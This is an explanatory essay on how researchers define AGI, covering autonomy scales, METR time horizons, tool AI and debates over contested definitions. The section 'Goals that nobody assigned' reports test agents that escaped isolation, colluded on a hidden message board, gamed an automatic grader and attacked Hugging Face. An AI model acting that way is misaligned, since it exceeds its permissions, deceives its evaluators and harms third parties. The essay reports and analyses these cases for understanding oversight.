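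The level of the best living expert also matters because people have trouble judging work above it. Alpöge's project with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians could be sure the proof was correct before they understood it, but only because Lean had checked it. Most fields have nothing like Lean. People can often recognise work better than their own, as critics do, so they don't lose the ability to judge a system as soon as it overtakes them. But if a system gave better medical or military advice than any living expert, and the experts disagreed with it, they might be unable to tell whether it was right until someone had followed the advice.

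## Must an AGI be able to work on its own?

Even when experts can't tell whether a system's advice is right, somebody has to decide whether the system may act on that advice without the experts. Some definitions of AGI, including Aguirre's and the one in OpenAI's Charter, require independence. Morris and colleagues treat it as a choice people make when they deploy a system. They object that requiring deployment would bring legal and social hurdles into the definition that have nothing to do with what the system can do.

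The dispute is harder to settle because people use "autonomous" for three different things. An AI agent that does a company's accounts might have the ability to close the books for the month without help. It might have permission to pay the bills without anyone's approval. Or it might have a goal that nobody gave it, and decide that the company should drop a supplier that mistreats its workers.

An agent can have breadth, depth or independence without the others. A very good accountant may still need a signature for every payment, while a simple program can move money on the first of each month without one.

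### Permission to act

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on six levels, according to how a person and an AI divide the work. The last column below gives the ratings, taken from their matrix of narrow and general systems, at which they think each arrangement is likely to work. Ratings in brackets are those at which they think it might just be possible.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability needed |
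|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and hands over the dull parts | Grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI (Emerging Narrow AI) |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI (Competent Narrow AI) |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI (Emerging AGI) |
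| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives feedback or does some parts | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI (Exceptional Narrow AI) |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistant that runs by itself | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

A narrow system generally needs a higher rating than a general one to fill the same role, because a general system's abilities are uneven. An "Emerging AGI" may already be Competent or Expert at the task someone wants done.

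The ratings give the most independence a system can have, and people may prefer to allow much less. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learner drivers and examiners will need cars that don't.

According to the table, full autonomy should come with systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at most tasks. By 2026, companies were already letting agents work for days at a time, although the same models fell short of ordinary professionals at many jobs. This doesn't quite refute the table, because the table's prediction is about when a level of autonomy will succeed, not when somebody will try it. Morris and colleagues assume that a Level 5 agent behaves as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when it should, but a company can hand over control before either is true.

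In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to work without its user, and they name five levels after the role the user keeps. To show that the level is a design choice, they imagine an agent with a fixed model and fixed tools that is asked, at each level, to help the user understand what generative AI has done to the US economy since 2022.

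A user who is an *operator* plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. A *collaborator* edits the plan the agent drafts, splits the work with it, and can take over at any point. When the user is a *consultant*, the agent plans and does the work but asks which topics to explore further. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control. An *approver* hears from the agent only when a lot is at stake. An *observer* can do little except watch and, in an emergency, shut the agent down.

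"Level 3" and "consultant" mean different things on different scales of AI autonomy, so readers need to check which scale is being used. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that waits for a person to call on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user of an AI that is running the project.

Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI. This makes sense for engineers who connect many agents, but it oddly means that an agent that checked every step with a second AI would have low autonomy on their scale, even if no person had looked at its work for a month. How far people are in control depends on whether a human is anywhere in the chain.

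Some companies now grade ability and permission separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that grades each system's capability from C1 to C5 and its permission from A1 to A5. The capability grade sets the highest permission a system can have. The company decides how much to grant within that limit, depending on the risk and on whether people can undo the system's actions.

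One ExxonMobil system repairs data from drilling sensors. It is rated C4 for capability because it can take a goal such as "find and fix data gaps" and carry it through several stages. The company runs it at A3, where a person supervises it and approves important actions, because a careless repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is at the bottom of a well. The company can raise or lower either system's permission without reassessing its capability.

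That seems the right way to treat permission in a definition of AGI too, because the drilling system did not become less intelligent when its supervisor came back. Morris and colleagues therefore have the better argument about permission.

Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI does require some ability to work independently, as part of breadth and depth. If the cognitive tasks that an AGI must do include running a research project for a month, a system that needs help every hour fails at one of them. The matrix's general column also includes knowing when to ask for help, and no one could sensibly leave a system alone if it lacked that ability.

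### How METR measures work without help

The best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It measures how long the tasks an agent can finish would take a person.

The researchers first timed skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists on most of a set of 170 tasks, and estimated the times for the rest. The people they timed had about five years' experience on average. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a certain kind of program, took seconds. One of the harder ones, making a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, took eight hours. The length of a timed task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours,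 the square root of 1 × 4.

AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a computer marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

- p is the chance that the agent succeeds.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the agent's time horizon.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
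- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%.

When a task's length t equals the horizon h, log h and log t cancel out and the agent's chance of success is 50%. Fitting the model means finding the h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures.

Succeeding half the time is not very reliable, so METR also reports the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two. On this curve, cutting a task's length to a fifth multiplies the odds of success by four, so the odds rise from 4 to 1 at two hours to 16 to 1 (94%) at 24 minutes and 64 to 1 (98%) at about five minutes. An employer who needed 99% reliability would have to restrict the agent to tasks of about three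 minutes.

Those last figures extrapolate the curve further than METR would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation gives no 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. But 99% reliability is closer to what someone would want before letting an agent pay bills unsupervised.

Horizons have grown fast. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour, and horizons had been doubling every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than tripling every year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.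 At that pace they grow tenfold in a year. METR needed the harder tasks because its old set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, as it had warned since May.

If the old ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of roughly four and a half to seven hours. That is in line with the figure for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview from early 2026, whose 80% horizon Naam estimates at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

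### What a 27-hour horizon leaves out

A 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person. It does not mean that an agent can work unattended for 27 hours, and METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent that solves 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems has done a one-hour task 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could have shared the work.

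The 50% is an average across tasks, but it is also easy to misread as the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help with only some of its failures.

The biggest problem is that most of METR's tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at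 writing code for the software that runs finished models.

Much of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to the code, while OpenAI presumably estimates how long its own staff would need. On a few tasks from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take an insider about 1.5 to 5.5 hours, which fits OpenAI's result quite well.

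The gap is harder to explain at higher reliability. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's older results are 33 and 41 times greater. Unfamiliarity with the code could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it. In real work, an agent can fail a ten-minute job because the instructions were unclear, whereas METR writes its instructions to be clear.

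Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes other limits of METR's original tasks. A computer can mark all of them, none involve dealing with other agents, and few penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. That conclusion goes too far, because Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness and found that agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones.

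The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most of METR's tasks come with everything needed to do them, so an agent has little chance to show that it knows when to stop and ask somebody, a skill Morris and colleagues consider essential.

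The time-horizon estimates are imprecise. Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the plausible range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Some of the early growth was therefore easy to achieve: going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. The models passed that point before March 2025, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks doesn't explain the growth since then.

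### Goals that nobody assigned

An agent could do a month's work without help or approval and still have no goals except those someone gave it. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls this weak autonomy. A strongly autonomous agent sets its own goals and values, and in Yamada's scheme it must also be able to rebuild the standards by which it judges its actions. Philosophers usually mean something like strong autonomy when they use the word "autonomy". Kant, for example, held that a moral agent gives itself its laws.

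Definitions of AGI based on work don't require strong autonomy. An excellent employee may spend a career on other people's goals, and a system with no goals of its own could meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Requiring strong autonomy would also give developers a reason to build something few customers want, since a company that buys an accounting agent doesn't want it to pursue goals of its own.

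The line between weak and strong autonomy is blurry, because an agent with a broad goal has to choose smaller ones, and it may choose some that its owners would have forbidden. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

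Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that they had found ways to cheat and were trying to get the cheats past the automatic marker, and that the attack became part of their research into how the marker worked.

These agents could act alone, though they weren't permitted to. A permission grade records what a company intends and constrains an agent only if something enforces it. The incident was unusually large, but METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

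It is less clear whether the agents set their own goals. OpenAI gave them the goal of doing well on the test, and breaking into Hugging Face was a terrible way to pursue it. This looks like weak autonomy. But some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. One wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning and, after trying to delay, went ahead with an experiment that would make it fail. OpenAI had not asked them to put the group first. That preference may have come from their training or developed on the message board.

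### Broad and deep, but not independent

Incidents like this are one reason some researchers want AI with great breadth and depth but little independence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI. He points out that doing better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because existing human physicists could use better tools.

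Aguirre's tools include general systems that answer questions without taking any action, and composite systems made of many AI components and ordinary programs, in which no single component comes close to AGI. People would make the important decisions. Any part that acted alone would need a guarantee, meaning a number for how likely it is to fail and a reason to believe that number. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. In 2025 Aguirre thought such proofs were feasible only for short programs and simple properties, but that AI might extend them to much larger programs. AI has since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check, although someone still has to state in mathematical terms what "under control" means.

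In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Some would develop new services, so the collection could keep widening its range without any single agent pursuing long-term goals in the world. In 2025 the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but would have no goals of its own. It could also estimate whether another AI's planned action would cause harm, and so help people block harmful actions.

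If any of these designs worked well enough, Morris and colleagues could call the result an AGI, while Aguirre would not. Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis suggests that a system can have depth, at least, without being fully independent.

The usual reply is that people won't be satisfied with tools. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would beat tools in the market because a human who has to approve everything slows the system down. For example, suppose a job would take a person three hours, and an agent can do it in 60 steps. If the person needs two minutes to check each step, supervision takes two hours and saves only one. Checking only the finished work for 15 minutes saves two and three-quarter hours, and users will be tempted to do that even if they miss a few more mistakes.

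People who have good agents value them. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% in a month. In response to one question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Other workers would probably give up less, since these researchers work for a company that sells agents and few people are better placed to get good results from them.

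The pressure is weaker where mistakes are expensive. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, where a person supervises any actions the agent takes. Retrieving a pump from the bottom of an oil well is much harder than discarding bad code, so customers in that industry may well keep paying for a tool rather than a system that works on its own.

A harder problem for tool AI is that independence is easy to add. Someone can write a short program that prompts a question-answering system for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. This loop is a simple harness, and it turns the system into an agent. The agent won't be a good one if the system plans badly or misses its own mistakes, but a system with enough breadth and depth would plan well and notice its mistakes. A developer that wants to keep such a system a tool therefore has to control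 what customers connect it to, which is very difficult once they can download the model and run it themselves.

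## Why do researchers not agree on a definition?

Researchers disagree about more than independence when they define AGI. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, Hendrycks and colleagues use ten abilities from human testing, and OpenAI's Charter refers to paid work. Most people in the field have heard of these definitions, so they aren't disagreeing out of ignorance. They may want to use the word for different purposes, or they may be choosing between lists of tasks when no list is right. They also disagree about whether it matters how a system arrives at its answers, and they accuse one another of changing the standard.

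### People value different things

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that definitions of AGI contain a range of incompatible values. For example, someone interested in the labour market defines AGI by the jobs it could do, while Aguirre, who worries about losing control of AI, includes independence in the definition. No experiment could show that either of them cares about the wrong thing.

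In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts that cause this kind of argument "essentially contested". He compared two disputes about a picture. If two people disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera, they still agree about what the words mean, and an expert can settle the matter. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they probably disagree about what art is. Gallie counted art, democracy and social justice as essentially contested because using these concepts properly inevitably involves arguing about their proper use. He thought no argument could end these disputes, although each side could have perfectly respectable arguments and evidence.

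His main example is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. The champions are the team that plays best, but each team has its own style. One relies on speed, another on aim and another on spin. At any moment, the team with the most and loudest supporters is in effect the champion. The other teams' supporters still call their own side the true champions and try to win people over.

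The argument about AGI sounds a lot like this, with breadth, depth and independence in place of speed, aim and spin. Gallie lists seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, and AGI meets most of them.

| Condition | Democracy, according to Gallie | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| It names an achievement that people value | "Is it democratic?" has become the main question about any major policy | Mostly: many researchers treat it as a goal, but others use the word for a danger |
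| It has several parts, though people value it as a whole | Choosing and removing governments, equal access to office, taking part in politics | Yes: breadth, depth and often independence |
| People can rank the parts differently | Western countries usually put elections first | Yes: Agüera y Arcas puts breadth first, while Aguirre insists on independence |
| Changing circumstances can alter what counts, in ways nobody can predict | People raise or lower their democratic targets as conditions change | Yes: new systems raise new questions, such as whether notes in a file are a memory |
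| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | People use the word to attack and to defend | Usually true of researchers, less often of headlines |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | A long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality | Doubtful: the human mind is the obvious example, but some people deny that it is general |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop the achievement | Gallie leaves this open | Unclear: it has produced better tests, but also a lot of confusion |

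The doubt about the original example matters because the last two conditions are meant to separate a contested concept from a merely confused one. LeCun denies that human intelligence is general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, saying there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Even people who accept the human mind as their example differ on which of its abilities to copy. Gubrud wanted machines that could do human jobs, while Voss wanted machines that could learn.

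Gallie considers the objection that his bowling teams may have different aims. If one is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, they have nothing to argue about. This is partly true of AGI. A system that can do most office work differs from one that learns new skills as quickly as a person, and someone who wants one needn't object to the other. If each had its own name, much of the argument would probably stop. Some of it would continue, because "AGI" also implies that a machine has matched what is most impressive about people, and both sides want the word for the kind of system they want.

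Philosophers don't all accept that essentially contested concepts exist. In a dissertation on Gallie's idea, Pennanen (2021) concludes that attempts to firmly establish that they do have arguably failed. He rejects the view that such concepts have a special structure and instead studies how people use them to persuade others in reasonable disagreements. This approach suits AGI well. An engineer can use the term without contesting anything, by writing "AGI, meaning a score of 90% on this test", but someone who announces that AGI has arrived is usually trying to persuade people of something.

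Values can't explain all the disagreement, however, because even people with the same purpose have to choose which tasks to use and how to count them. Morris and colleagues want to measure progress and leave out physical tasks, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. But Morris and colleagues require a system to match the median skilled adult at "most" tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks on ten abilities.

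### No set of tasks is neutral

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this choice is unavoidable. He thinks that one-sentence definitions fail because "human level" has no fixed baseline, and because no system can solve every problem or learn equally well from every kind of data. He treats AGI as a relation between a system and its circumstances, which he writes as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

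- A is the agent.
- T is the family of tasks it might face.
- μ (the Greek letter mu) gives the probability of each task coming up.
- Π (capital pi) is the rule for scoring its performance.
- B is its budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools.

An agent must meet nine conditions to count as an AGI. They include learning within a task, getting better at new tasks through practice on others, combining skills, coping with small changes, pursuing goals and knowing how likely it is to succeed. The condition for breadth is

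P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where τ (tau) is a task drawn at random according to μ. In words, the agent must reach the standard θ on all but a small share δ of the tasks it is likely to meet.

Majumdar's central result is that the same system can be an AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. Suppose we tolerate failure on 10% of tasks, and a system reaches the standard on every written task but fails every task that involves a phone call. The system is broad enough if calls make up 5% of the tasks, but not if they make up 20%.

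He also proves that if we allow every possible mix of tasks, a system's guaranteed average score is its score on its worst task, because a tester could choose a mix containing only that task. The system discussed earlier, whose ten percentile scores averaged 60.3, would be guaranteed only a 5. To be general for any mix, a system must therefore be good at every task, a standard no one applies to people.

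Some of the paper's other conclusions are stronger than its proofs. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make an AGI stop being one, but his proof moves a share of the probability larger than the tolerated failure rate onto a task the system fails. A small change is enough only if the system is already close to that rate. With a tolerance of 10%, a system that fails nothing would lose its AGI status only if more than 10% of the probability moved to a task it fails. A system that already fails 9% of the time would lose it if just over 1% did.

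His theorem about robustness has a similar problem. It treats any chance of a system getting worse as a failure, even though his condition allows for some. If performance drops on 1% of tasks and the standard allows drops on 10%, the system still meets it.

Majumdar's result on transfer is more encouraging than his description of it as a limit on generalisation suggests. It limits only how misleading an agent's practice score can be, not how well the agent can do on new tasks. If an agent practises on *n* tasks drawn at random from a mix and its scores run from 0 to 1, the expected gap between its average on those tasks and its average on the whole mix is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* measures how much the trained agent depends on the particular tasks it practised on. If *I* is 2, the expected gap is at most 0.2 after 100 tasks and 0.02 after 10,000.

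Majumdar argues that no computer procedure can certify AGI. Under Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. He concludes that an AI can't reliably check whether it or its successor is an AGI, so any plan for self-improvement that depends on such a check is badly posed.

Rice's theorem also rules out a universal procedure for deciding whether a program will ever print the word "hello", but programmers routinely find this out about particular programs. Majumdar gives his agents a limited budget, and if there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit, a tester can in principle run them all and count the successes. A developer that wants to improve a model needs good evidence about that model, not a procedure that works for every possible program.

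The central result matters for practical definitions because it shows that the mix of tasks can decide whether a system counts as AGI. The same generation of models had a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks and perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own research work. Majumdar is right that "AGI by 2030" means little if nobody says which tasks count. But he goes too far in calling all such forecasts category errors, because a forecast that names a test and a score has a clear meaning. A driving test also depends on the roads the examiner picks, and some people who pass in a flat, quiet town would struggle on a mountain pass. Driving licences are still useful because the roads are reasonably typical and people who can drive on some can usually learn to drive on others.

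The choice of tasks in a definition matters more for AI than for people because AI's abilities are so uneven. Psychologists can use quite different intelligence tests because people who do well on one tend to do well on others. But an AI system that can prove theorems may be unable to finish a freelance design project, so researchers using different, reasonable lists of tasks can reach opposite conclusions about whether it qualifies.

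### What a system does, or how it does it

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that it does. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but note that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

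Chen and colleagues base their argument on how people judge one another. People decide that a colleague is intelligent without looking inside her head. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way, by letting evidence accumulate rather than relying on a single test.

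Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached the lower two tiers. They didn't require the third, which few people reach.

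Chen and colleagues answer most objections by pointing to people who have the same limitation. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking could hardly move and was no less intelligent for it. They accept that models need far more examples than children do, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. As for independence, they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

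Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues confuse doing well on tests with intelligence. Developers can train a model on a test or on similar material, and the model may then do badly when real conditions differ slightly from the test. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could also do it with photographs they had never seen, but few would conclude from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

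Their best evidence comes from a comparison of how humans and language models judge news sources. The two often agreed about which sources were reliable, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often became less confident or declined to judge. The models tended to answer confidently, even when the material they were given stated that the matter was uncertain. Agreement with people on easy cases would therefore be a poor guide to how the models would handle hard ones.

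This is a good reason not to rely on final answers alone. But overconfidence is also behaviour, and a test could measure it by including cases where the right response is to withhold judgement. Much of this dispute is therefore about which behaviour to test, and better tests could resolve it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker support for their case, because a technology's economic effect depends on prices, regulation and how quickly companies reorganise. Chen and colleagues also reject profitability as a measure of intelligence.

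The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection in the comments at Daily Nous. An enormous table that listed a suitable reply to everything anyone could type would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that how a machine produces its answers matters, and that knowing something is a computer rather than a person is relevant evidence about whether it is intelligent. Similarly, a shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully if people have been putting convincing fakes on the shelves.

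The lookup table shows that intelligence and good answers are different things, but it reveals little about real AI. Using only letters and spaces, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible 100-character messages, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. Any real system that answers new questions well must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole replies. Maudlin says the table's size is irrelevant because language models are much smaller and still give mostly good answers without being intelligent. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

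Another letter in *Nature* objected to comparing people and models as if both were sealed boxes. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci calls this symmetry fictitious. Engineers built the models and know in principle how they work, while nobody designed the human mind. However, knowing how a model learns to predict words doesn't tell us how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original commentary, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

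Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent too. They define AGI by what humans can do, but accuse people who want it to have a body of being biased towards humans. If catching a ball is partly a cognitive task, critics have a reason to ask for a body under that definition.

Even if the two sides agreed on every test result, they would still disagree about a system with no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories. A third commenter compares models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and thinks such deficits don't stop someone from being generally intelligent. That seems right, and it supports Chen and colleagues if the question is whether a mind is general. But the comparison doesn't help someone who needs a system that can learn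 a new job.

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) reject the comparison with individuals altogether, because they regard human intelligence as social, embodied and collective. On this view, even the best expert's results depend partly on teachers, colleagues and libraries. A language model's results also depend on other people, though, since it learned from what millions of them wrote.

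### Does the standard rise or fall?

People who think AGI is here often complain that others raise the standard whenever a machine reaches it. Chen and colleagues note that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than AI models have provided. According to Johnson, they also object to demands for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody makes of an ordinary person.

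Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that people have weakened the definition of AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the term originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, and broadly kept that meaning for years. In their view, people then redefined it as good benchmark results or the ability to do a large share of paid work, often as commercial incentives grew.

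There was never an agreed standard, although both complaints assume there was. In 1997, Gubrud already defined AGI by the jobs it could do, so the economic version is as old as the term. Voss wanted a machine that could learn at roughly the level of an animal, which is a lower standard than almost anyone uses now. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the original meaning, but it fits poorly with their view that mechanisms matter. The definition measures only success in different environments, so a system could get a perfect score whatever was going on inside it.

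Still, individuals can change their own standards. Gallie expected this, and wrote of the "bold raising or sagacious lowering" of targets by teams that want to be champions. Raising the standard is fair when a success reveals something the old test missed. After Deep Blue, for example, people had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar point about the Turing test, which the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed by exploiting its judges' gullibility.

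It is less fair to add a demand unrelated to the original idea, such as requiring a discovery that almost no human could make before calling a system as intelligent as a human. Replacing a test doesn't always change the standard. Chollet's organisation has replaced its puzzles twice as models improved, but his definition of intelligence is still the one he published in 2019.

Changing the wording of a question can alter researchers' forecasts much as changing the standard would. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labour, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance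 by 2116.

The surveyed researchers expected full automation of jobs to become possible 69 years after machines could do every task better than people. These answers are hard to reconcile. Jobs consist of tasks, so such machines could presumably do every job, and full automation should become possible no later than they do. Perhaps "every task" made the researchers think of tasks such as translation and coding, while "every occupation" made them think of nurses and priests. They also answered questions about particular occupations before the question about all occupations, which may have made a difference.

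The dates are now outdated, because the researchers gave them before AI agents could work for hours and before AI proved any famous conjecture. But the wording effect is still a good reason to distrust forecasts of "AGI" that don't give the exact question. Two experts who expect the same progress could give dates decades apart if they were asked differently worded questions, and a newspaper could mistake a change in the question for a dramatic change of opinion.

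### Should researchers drop the term?

Some researchers think it would be better to stop aiming for AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared word creates an illusion of agreement. Two teams can both say they are working towards AGI while trying to build quite different things, without anyone noticing that they ought to discuss which is worth building.

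Some researchers think that vague goals lead to bad science. If a researcher says that a model has "imagination" because it can link an object to its wider visual context, it isn't clear what result would prove the claim wrong. AGI is so loosely defined that almost any improvement can look like a step towards it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that people use generality to put off difficult decisions. They call this "generality debt", after the technical debt that programmers build up when they take shortcuts that they have to fix later. A hospital that orders a system to summarise patients' records has to decide what the summaries must include and which mistakes are unacceptable. A developer building a general assistant can leave such questions until later, when they may be harder to answer. The word "general" also has at least eight meanings in machine learning, including handling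 many tasks, handling many kinds of data and succeeding on tasks that weren't in the training data.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals, with more disciplines and communities helping to choose them. If researchers need a single unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That would be a better aim than AGI in some ways, but it would hardly reduce disagreement, because people have long disagreed about what benefits human beings.

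Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2025 that AGI is not a useful milestone, because AI does not suddenly transform the economy at any level of ability. Companies have to find uses for a new system, change how they work and learn to trust it. On this view, a government that knew a system qualified as AGI could infer little about what would happen in the next year. This is a strong argument against treating the arrival of AGI as a single event, though it would be weaker if AI agents could do much of the reorganising themselves.

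The philosopher Shannon Vallor raises a more fundamental objection by comparing general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning materials gave off. If general intelligence doesn't exist either, researchers disagree about its definition because there is no correct one to find. A 2025 post on the blog 4gravitons, *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, replies that Vallor overlooks the term's economic meaning. Economic terms can be useful without naming a single thing in nature. "Skilled labour" covers jobs as different as welding and accounting, but employers and governments still need the term.

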